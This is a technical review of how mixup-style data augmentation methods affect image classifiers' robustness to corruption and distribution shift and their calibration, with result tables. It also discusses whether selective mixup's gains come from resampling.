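An average over 15 kinds of corruption can hide large differences. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C can differ by more than 40 points between two kinds at the same nominal strength. Most ordinary networks already reach about 95% at the mildest setting, which leaves little room to improve. The researchers adjusted the strengths to make the kinds more comparable. With these adjustments, an ordinary 18-layer network's accuracy falls from about 86% at the mildest level to 52% at the harshest, with similar figures for each kind.

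Spatial frequency is one explanation for the differences. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, ranging from low-frequency patterns that vary smoothly across the image to high-frequency patterns that change from pixel to pixel. Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low ones. Yin and co-workers found in 2019 that training on noisy images improved accuracy under noise and blur but could lower it under fog and reduced contrast.

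Hendrycks and colleagues tested sensitivity to frequency by adding one wave pattern at a time to the CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinary network was robust to low frequencies, but its error exceeded 80% for some high ones. Cutout didn't fix this, whereas AugMix made the network much more robust at middle and high frequencies.

They didn't run this test on mixup, but there is some reason to expect a different pattern, with mixup helping more with fog and reduced contrast than with noise. Most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, so the second image in a blend acts mainly as a smooth disturbance that also lowers the contrast of the first. The Taylor expansion of the mixup loss also suggests this pattern, because it penalises steep slopes only in directions in which the training images differ, and these are mostly low-frequency. However, Liu and co-workers found that accuracy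 on images with heavy Gaussian noise kept rising during long mixup training, so mixup may help with noise too.

CutMix keeps the fine detail of each patch, so a network trained on such images can still rely on texture, which noise and blur destroy. This is a plausible but unproven explanation for CutMix's poor results on corrupted images. Yang and colleagues note that reliance on texture is a leading explanation for failures on these images, but they also cite a large evaluation in which several similar explanations did not hold up.

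Frequency can't be the whole explanation for AugMix either. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered error, measured as a percentage of AlexNet's, by 21 points for reduced contrast but only 8 for fog, although both mainly affect low frequencies. Its second-largest gain was 18 points, for motion blur. Hendrycks and colleagues had excluded blurring and contrast changes from AugMix's operations, but averaging an image with shifted and rotated copies of itself produces something like motion blur and weakens contrast. The blended images may therefore resemble some of the test corruptions.

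### New photographs and drawings

If much of AugMix's success comes from augmentations that resemble the test corruptions, its advantage should shrink on uncorrupted images. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain new photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Pinto and colleagues tested a wide 28-layer network on both. Their method, RegMixup, is a version of mixup that also trains on the unmixed images. The figures below are changes in accuracy relative to ordinary training.

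| Training method | CIFAR-10, change (points) | CIFAR-10-C, change (points) | CIFAR-10.1, change (points) | CIFAR-10.2, change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | +0.87 | +5.08 | +0.56 | +1.76 |
| RegMixup | +1.32 | +6.53 | +2.06 | +3.26 |
| CutMix | +0.56 | −5.20 | +0.45 | +2.27 |
| AugMix | +0.26 | +13.42 | +0.87 | +1.11 |

AugMix raises accuracy by 13 points on the corrupted images but by only about 1 point on each set of new photographs. CutMix lowers accuracy by 5 points on the corrupted images but raises it by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10.2, more than either AugMix or plain mixup does. Accuracy on corrupted images is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on new photographs. Pinto and colleagues suspect that AugMix benefits because its alterations resemble the synthetic corruptions.

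Mixup and RegMixup improve accuracy on all four test sets, which is some evidence of a general benefit. However, the gains on new photographs are modest. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so mixup's gain of 0.56 points means about 11 more images classified correctly.

For ImageNet, Pinto and colleagues used four shifted test sets: ImageNet-R (renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-V2 (new photographs), and ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier 50-layer network had misclassified). The table gives accuracy and adaptive ECE, which uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, for a 50-layer network. The ECE figures were calculated after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet images.

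| Test set | Ordinary, accuracy (%) | Mixup, accuracy (%) | RegMixup, accuracy (%) | Ordinary, ECE (%) | Mixup, ECE (%) | RegMixup, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 36.41 | 39.05 | 39.76 | 13.56 | 12.08 | 13.30 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.76 | 3.29 | 5.96 | 44.90 | 44.63 | 41.18 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.53 | 64.58 | 65.66 | 4.13 | 4.28 | 3.38 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.72 | 26.34 | 26.98 | 14.48 | 15.26 | 15.35 |

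On ordinary ImageNet images, mixup raised accuracy by 0.55 points and RegMixup by 1.08. Their gains on renditions and drawings were two to five times as large, which suggests some robustness to changes of style. On ImageNet-V2, mixup gained almost nothing, and RegMixup gained about as much as on ordinary images. RegMixup beat AugMix on all four sets. AugMix raised accuracy by 1.9 points on renditions but slightly lowered it on ImageNet-A.

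Mixup is better calibrated than ordinary training on two of the four sets and worse on the other two, with ECE differences of 1.5 points or less. RegMixup has a lower ECE than ordinary training on three sets but the highest ECE on drawings.

RegMixup improves most on ImageNet-A, where nearly all of its 3.7-point drop in ECE comes from 3.2 extra points of accuracy rather than from more cautious predictions. Almost every answer on this dataset is wrong, so ECE is close to average confidence minus accuracy. Adding accuracy to ECE gives an average confidence of about 48% for ordinary training and mixup and 47% for RegMixup. RegMixup is therefore still badly overconfident, since only 6% of its answers are right.

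Without temperature scaling, mixup has a lower ECE than ordinary training on all four sets, with 14.7% against 20.5% on renditions and 18.3% against 22.9% on drawings. Ordinary training's larger calibration errors come from overconfidence, and a temperature fitted on familiar images reduces it enough to remove most of mixup's advantage.

That kind of temperature can also make calibration worse. The 50-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with mixup was underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature was 0.82, which raised its confidence everywhere. Its ECE on CIFAR-10.2 then rose from 7.7% to 10.6%, while the ECE of ordinary training fell from 12.2% to 8.9%, leaving mixup the worse calibrated of the two. Someone who expects shifted images might do better not to rescale such a network's confidence.

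### When corruption accuracy and calibration diverge

Hendrycks and colleagues' calibration results on CIFAR-10 also depend on the test images. They measured calibration without temperature scaling, using a variant of the ECE that takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Averaged over four networks, mixup raised this error from 5.7% to 13.9% on clean images but lowered it from 23.0% to 11.4% on corrupted ones. Ordinary networks stay confident on corrupted images while their accuracy falls, so the lower confidence that mixup teaches improves calibration on those images but worsens it on clean ones. CutMix lowered the calibration error on corrupted images to 19.6%, even though networks trained with CutMix misclassified slightly more of them than ordinary networks did.

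Hu and colleagues studied mixing methods that make a network accurate on corrupted images but badly calibrated. Their remedy comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network for the worst data distribution within a set distance ρ of the training data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. Finding the worst distribution at every step would take too much computation, so they approximate it with a penalty:

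(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ · [(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)‖^q]^(1/q)

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how quickly the loss changes as the pixels change. If a small change in the pixels can raise the loss sharply, the loss on nearby distributions can be much higher than on the training data, and the penalty is large. The exponent q depends on the version of the Wasserstein distance. With q = 2 and two examples whose gradients have lengths 1 and 3, the bracketed part is 2.24, and ρ = 0.002 gives a penalty of about 0.0045. Hu and colleagues apply the formula to mixed examples, so they use it together with mixing.

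These are their results for an 18-layer network, without temperature scaling:

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C, ECE (%) | CIFAR-100-C, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-C, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.45 | 17.56 | 49.40 | 27.01 |
| Mixup | 79.25 | 12.44 | 53.29 | 11.64 |
| Mixup with the penalty | 80.75 | 7.25 | 54.24 | 9.80 |
| NoisyMix | 91.47 | 20.76 | 71.60 | 21.88 |
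| NoisyMix with the penalty | 91.72 | 7.77 | 71.46 | 12.95 |

NoisyMix is 16 points more accurate than ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C but has a higher ECE. Adding the penalty cuts the ECE by 13 points and changes the accuracy by only 0.25. Training can therefore change how confident a network is with little effect on its answers. This means that a network's accuracy on damaged images doesn't show whether to trust its confidence on them.

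Most of NoisyMix's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C must come from underconfidence. The network is wrong on only 8.5% of the images, so overconfidence can account for at most 8.5 points of its 20.76% ECE. A temperature below 1 might have removed much of the error without the penalty, which requires extra computation during training.

Weaker mixing can also reduce calibration error. When Hu and colleagues lowered NoisyMix's α from 1 to 0.2, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C stayed at about 91.5% and its ECE fell from 21.17% to 4.17%, lower than the ECE achieved with the penalty at α = 1. On CIFAR-100-C, the same change cut the ECE from 21.67% to 4.07% but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Much of the apparent conflict between robustness and calibration therefore comes from mixing too strongly.

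The improvement from the penalty seems consistent. It lowered the ECE on corrupted images in all six comparisons with the 18-layer network and all six with a wide 28-layer one. But Hu and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the improvement varied widely. With the wider network, for example, NoisyMix's ECE on CIFAR-100-C fell only from 24.59% to 18.44%.

### Vision transformers and pretrained models

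Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained from scratch, often on 32×32-pixel images. Many current classifiers are vision transformers or start from a large pretrained model, and these findings may not apply to them.

Training recipes for transformers often alternate at random between mixup and CutMix. On Pinto and colleagues' wide convolutional network, this reached 84.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, higher than mixup, CutMix or RegMixup. But on CIFAR-10-C, it reached only 77.6%, compared with 81.7% for mixup alone and 76.6% for ordinary training. CutMix seems to cancel most of mixup's protection against corruption, at least in that network.

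*MergeMix* (2025) compares mixing methods for transformers when part of the image is hidden. On unobstructed ImageNet images, the small transformer DeiT-Small reached 78.7% accuracy with mixup and 80.2% with CutMix. With half of each image hidden, CutMix's lead was slightly smaller, at 72.9% to mixup's 71.9%. With 90% hidden, its lead grew to 6.6 points, at 39.7% to 33.1%. CutMix trains a network to recognise objects from fragments, and the benefit is clear only when very little of the image is visible. Here too, the gain depends on how closely the test images resemble the training images.

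The choice of network and training recipe can matter more than mixing alone. In Yang and colleagues' tests, mixup lowered the 50-layer network's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by 5 points. A modern recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimisation lowered it by 10 points, to 66.5%. The newer ConvNeXt-Base, trained with such a recipe, reached 53.6%.

Pretraining also affects robustness to shift. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset can give much better robustness than training from scratch. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning can also make a pretrained model less robust. Both can be true, because a fine-tuned model may lose some of its original robustness and still do better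 than one trained from scratch. In CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning has restored some of the lost robustness.

It is unclear how much mixup helps when CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on shifted images. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses mixup as a baseline in this setting and tests on renditions, sketches and three other shifted datasets. Its proposed method, a penalty that favours simpler functions, improved on standard fine-tuning on all five.

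Test-time adaptation adjusts a few of CLIP's parameters using altered copies of each test image, and many methods make these copies with AugMix. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compared AugMix with simple cropping and flipping and found that AugMix gave little or no improvement on most shifted datasets and lower accuracy on ImageNet-A.

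## Whether mixing helps when groups or domains shift

Noise and new drawing styles change how an image looks. Other shifts change how often a label occurs with a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird or the hospital a medical note came from.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that looks for mentions of substance abuse in notes from two hospitals. Suppose 60% of the first hospital's training notes contain such a mention, because researchers selected relevant patients there, compared with 15% of the second's, and 90% of the notes with a certain acronym come from the first hospital. The acronym has nothing to do with substance abuse, but the probability that a note containing it mentions substance abuse is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.555. If the first hospital later sends all its notes and only 10% of them mention substance abuse,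 that probability falls to 0.105, but a program that learned the acronym will still predict 0.555.

The training images in Waterbirds are 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land, so the background alone predicts the label correctly for 95% of them. Mixing random pairs does little to weaken this correlation, because in about 90% of the pairs both images come from the two large groups, so the background and the label still change together.

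### Choosing which pairs to mix

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed LISA in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. LISA mixes only selected pairs of examples, using two pairing rules. A "domain" in these rules is whatever supplies the misleading cue, such as the background or the hospital.

- Same label, different domains. The method blends a cow on grass with a cow on sand. The label stays "cow" while the background varies, so the background is no help in predicting the label.
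- Same domain, different labels. It blends a cow on grass with a camel on grass. The background stays the same while the label moves from "cow" to "camel", so the network has to use the animal.

At each training step, LISA picks one of the rules at random, with a probability set by cross-validation. Yao and colleagues used both rules equally on three of their four group-shift datasets. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, they used only the same-label rule. The misleading cue is digit colour in Coloured MNIST, hair colour in CelebA, and the demographic group a comment mentions in CivilComments. These are their accuracies on the worst group:

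| Training method | Coloured MNIST (%) | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary, with small groups upweighted | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| Random-pair mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Random-pair mixup, with upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| Mixup within each group, with upweighting | 71.6 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 69.3 |
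| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA does much better than ordinary training, but upweighting the small groups achieves 80% to 95% of that gain without mixing. LISA beats the better of the two upweighted mixup methods by 1.3 to 3.3 points. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, beats LISA on Waterbirds.

Yao and colleagues also proved, for Gaussian data with two classes and two domains, that LISA has a lower worst-group error than both ordinary training and random-pair mixup when the link between domain and label is strong enough. The theorem doesn't compare LISA with upweighting.

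### Domains absent from training

Yao and colleagues also tested LISA on five datasets with domain shift:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary (%) | Random-pair mixup (%) | Best other method (%) | LISA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides), average accuracy | 70.3 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst-group accuracy | 32.3 | 34.2 | 34.6 | 35.5 |
| RxRx1 (cell images), average accuracy | 29.9 | 26.5 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
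| Amazon (product reviews), 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| MetaShift (photographs), worst-group accuracy | 52.1 | 51.3 | 52.3 | 54.2 |

LISA has the highest accuracy in every row, though most margins are small. On Camelyon17, accuracy varied by about 6.5 points between runs. With ten runs per method, LISA's 6.8-point lead over ordinary training is about 2.4 standard errors, and its lead over the next-best method is less than one standard error.

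On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, LISA worked best when it ignored the domain and paired images by label alone. Yao and colleagues suggest that the domain and the label are only weakly linked in these datasets. On Camelyon17, mixing images with the same label from the same hospital gave 75.5% accuracy, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on mixing images from different hospitals.

The MetaShift results are better evidence that LISA helps with the shift itself. When Yao and colleagues moved the training backgrounds further from the test backgrounds in four steps, LISA's lead over ordinary training grew from 1.2 to 4.3 points.

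### Pairing changes how often each group appears

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, argue that these pairing rules also resample the training data, a side effect that earlier work missed. Resampling is a much older remedy for unbalanced data. Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of cows, 90 on grass and 10 on sand, and the method pairs each picture with a cow on the other background. Every pair then has one picture of each kind, so the share of pictures on sand rises from 10% to 50% before any blending. Each sand picture appears about ten times per pass through the data, once as the first image and nine times as a partner.

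Pairing different classes has a similar effect. With two classes, it makes them exactly equal. With C classes, if the method draws the partner's class evenly from the others, class i makes up this share of the partners:

p̃ᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) / (C − 1)

where pᵢ is its share of the original data. Classes with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% have partner shares of 10%, 45% and 45%. Averaging the two sets gives 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%, which is much closer to an even split.

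The group sizes in Waterbirds determine what each LISA rule does to the training data:

| Selection rule | Landbird on land (%) | Landbird on water (%) | Waterbird on land (%) | Waterbird on water (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 4 | 1 | 22 |
| Same bird, different background | 38.5 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Same background, different bird | 37 | 13 | 37 | 13 |
| Equal groups | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

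Under either rule, the background no longer predicts the bird, even if the method never blends the images. The second rule also makes the two kinds of bird equally common.

Choosing a different background without regard to the bird doesn't break the link between bird and background. Teney and colleagues found that waterbirds on land still made up only about 1% of the images. This may help explain why DomainMix, an earlier method that mixes across domains, reached only 53.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Yao and colleagues' tests.

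### Selection without blending

To separate the effects of resampling and blending, Teney and colleagues selected pairs as in selective mixup but trained on the images without blending them. They randomly dropped half the images to keep the batch the same size. Any difference from ordinary training then comes from resampling, and any further difference under selective mixup comes from blending. They ran each method nine times on five datasets.

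On Waterbirds, the best form of selective mixup did about as well as simply resampling the four groups equally. Random-pair mixup did worse than ordinary training. Teney and colleagues conclude that resampling explains the whole gain on this dataset.

On CivilComments, the best pairing rule was to match examples from the same domain but different classes, and it worked even better without blending the paired examples. No method beat resampling the groups equally. Yet the same paper elsewhere lists CivilComments among the datasets where mixing helps, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

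The other three datasets have test data from later years than the training data. MIMIC-Readmission contains hospital records, and the task is to predict whether a patient will return within 15 days. The larger class makes up 78.2% of the training records but only 66.5% of the later test records, so balancing the classes helps. Pairing records from different classes without blending them did as well as balancing, and blending those pairs improved results slightly. Blending random pairs drawn from balanced classes made almost no difference.

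For titles of scientific preprints in 172 categories, resampling and mixing both helped. Mixing raised accuracy by roughly the same amount with each pairing rule. Making all the categories equally common in the training data was very harmful, because the test data were much closer to the original proportions than to equal ones.

Mixing helped most clearly on yearbook portraits, where the task is to classify the person as male or female. Mixing within a class beat ordinary training without changing the class proportions, and combining it with equal sampling of the classes gave the best result. On CIFAR-10, same-class mixing lost most of mixup's accuracy gain, so keeping the label unchanged may be more useful when the style of the images changes.

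All five test sets are either more balanced than their training sets or scored with a measure that weights every group equally. Teney and colleagues predicted that the same pairing rules would lower accuracy if the test data were less balanced. They tested this by swapping the early and late yearbook portraits, and the methods that had helped now lowered accuracy. This is strong evidence for the resampling explanation, because the blending had not changed.

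### How much the resampling account explains

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad attributed "much" of the improvement to resampling in their 2023 preprint, but only "some" of it in the 2024 version. The later wording fits the results on the five datasets better. Bouniot and colleagues, who developed their own mixing method, accept the earlier, stronger claim.

The experiments may understate what blending can add. For the main Waterbirds and CivilComments results, Teney and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network, and such a classifier can't learn new features from blended examples. They report similar results when they trained the whole network, but the CivilComments results for that setup come from a single run.

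Resampling also can't explain LISA's gains on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, where LISA paired examples by label alone. This pairing leaves the proportions of classes and domains unchanged on average. Teney and colleagues didn't test these datasets.

The two groups disagree most directly on CivilComments, where Yao and colleagues found LISA 3.4 points better than upweighting. They used a larger language model and the same-label rule, so the experiments aren't equivalent. Teney and colleagues also report unexplained constants in LISA's published code that they couldn't resolve with its developers. They found large differences between published results for supposedly identical methods, so they reran every method in one code base.

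### Pairing examples with similar targets

In regression, where labels are numbers instead of classes, random mixing can produce badly wrong labels. For example, if the task is to predict which way a car is facing, an even blend of a car at 0 degrees and one at 180 degrees gets the label 90 degrees, although neither car faces that way.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *C-Mixup*, make similar targets more likely to meet. For an example with target yᵢ, the method draws a partner with target yⱼ with probability proportional to

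exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / (2σ²))

At σ = 2, a partner whose target differs by 1 is about 20 times as likely as one whose target differs by 5. A very large σ gives random-pair mixup, and a very small one is close to ordinary training.

This extends LISA's same-label rule to numbers, but it needs no domain labels. Two examples with similar targets may come from different domains, so blending them varies the misleading cue while the target barely changes. In one test, the task was to predict how far an item of clothing had been rotated. Redder images had larger angles in training, and the test set reversed that link. In the table, "error" is the root mean squared error, where lower is better, and for the correlations higher is better:

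| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Random-pair mixup | Best other method | C-Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated clothing, average error | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.153 | 0.146 |
| Crime rates in new states, worst-domain error | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| Video-game reaction times, worst-domain error | 10.182 | 9.206 | 7.444 | 7.362 |
| Wealth in new countries, worst-domain correlation | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
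| Drug–target interactions in later years, worst-domain correlation | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.458 |

C-Mixup is best in every row, while random-pair mixup is worse than ordinary training in two of the five. C-Mixup also helped on data without a shift. For example, when predicting aerofoil noise, the error was 2.901 with ordinary training, 3.730 with random-pair mixup and 2.717 with C-Mixup.

Choosing which examples to pair can also improve saliency-guided mixing. On the wealth dataset, which uses satellite images, adding C-Mixup's pairing to Puzzle Mix raised the worst-domain correlation from 0.47 to 0.50. Adding it to CutMix raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.53.

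Resampling is probably a smaller part of the explanation here, because drawing partners with similar targets keeps rare targets rare, much as same-class pairing does. But the main comparisons don't include training on the selected pairs without blending them, so they don't measure how much resampling contributes. Bouniot and colleagues also point out that C-Mixup calculates similarities across the whole training set before training starts, which is difficult with a large dataset.

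### Results on shared benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests many methods under the same rules on image domains absent from training. *HMOE* (2022) reran the benchmark with a stronger pretrained 50-layer network. Mixup between domains ranked second overall, a related method that also mixes across domains ranked third, and the best method without mixing ranked fourth. The paper included its own method in the comparison, and a high rank can reflect only a small difference in accuracy.

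DomainBed weights every domain equally in each training batch, for ordinary training as well as for mixup, so balancing the domains can't explain mixup's high rank. Resampling classes within domains could still contribute if the pairing rule depends on the label.

The hospital-notes benchmark from Tan and colleagues follows the same approach for text. It includes 19 algorithms, among them random-pair mixup, LISA and two forms of resampling. Researchers can control the strength of the misleading cue by setting the ratio of the label's frequency in one source to that in the other. In the opening example, that ratio falls from 4 in training to 0.67 in use. Tan and colleagues conclude that removing the link between source and label from the training data is still a strong baseline, which supports trying resampling first.

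Recent work still favours pairing examples that differ in the misleading attribute. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) compared three mixup pairing rules on the task of choosing questions in computerised exams, and these pairs gave the steadiest gains. The ablation compared only forms of mixup, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from blending.

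### What a fair test must include

A fair test of selective mixup needs to compare it with training on the same selected pairs without blending, and with ordinary resampling by class, by domain and by their combinations, because the best resampling scheme varies. Balancing the classes helped on the hospital records but seriously hurt performance on the preprint titles. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) applied domain resampling to every class-imbalance method it compared. The resampling hardly mattered when class imbalance was the main problem, but it helped when the imbalance differed between domains.

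Every method should have the same network, training length, image augmentation and number of tuning attempts. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (2022) follows DomainBed's protocol, which holds out 20% of each training domain for validation and fixes the range of settings in advance. LISA has an extra setting for how often to use each of its mixing rules, and its users must decide whether to ignore the domain, so rival methods need a comparable chance to adapt to each dataset. If researchers use group labels to select the best version of one method, they should do so for all.

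These choices, including when to stop training, must not use data from the test domain. On Camelyon17, accuracy varies by about 6.5 points between runs, so picking the best of ten runs with the same settings by accuracy at the test hospital would raise the result by about 10 points on average, which is more than LISA's lead over ordinary training.
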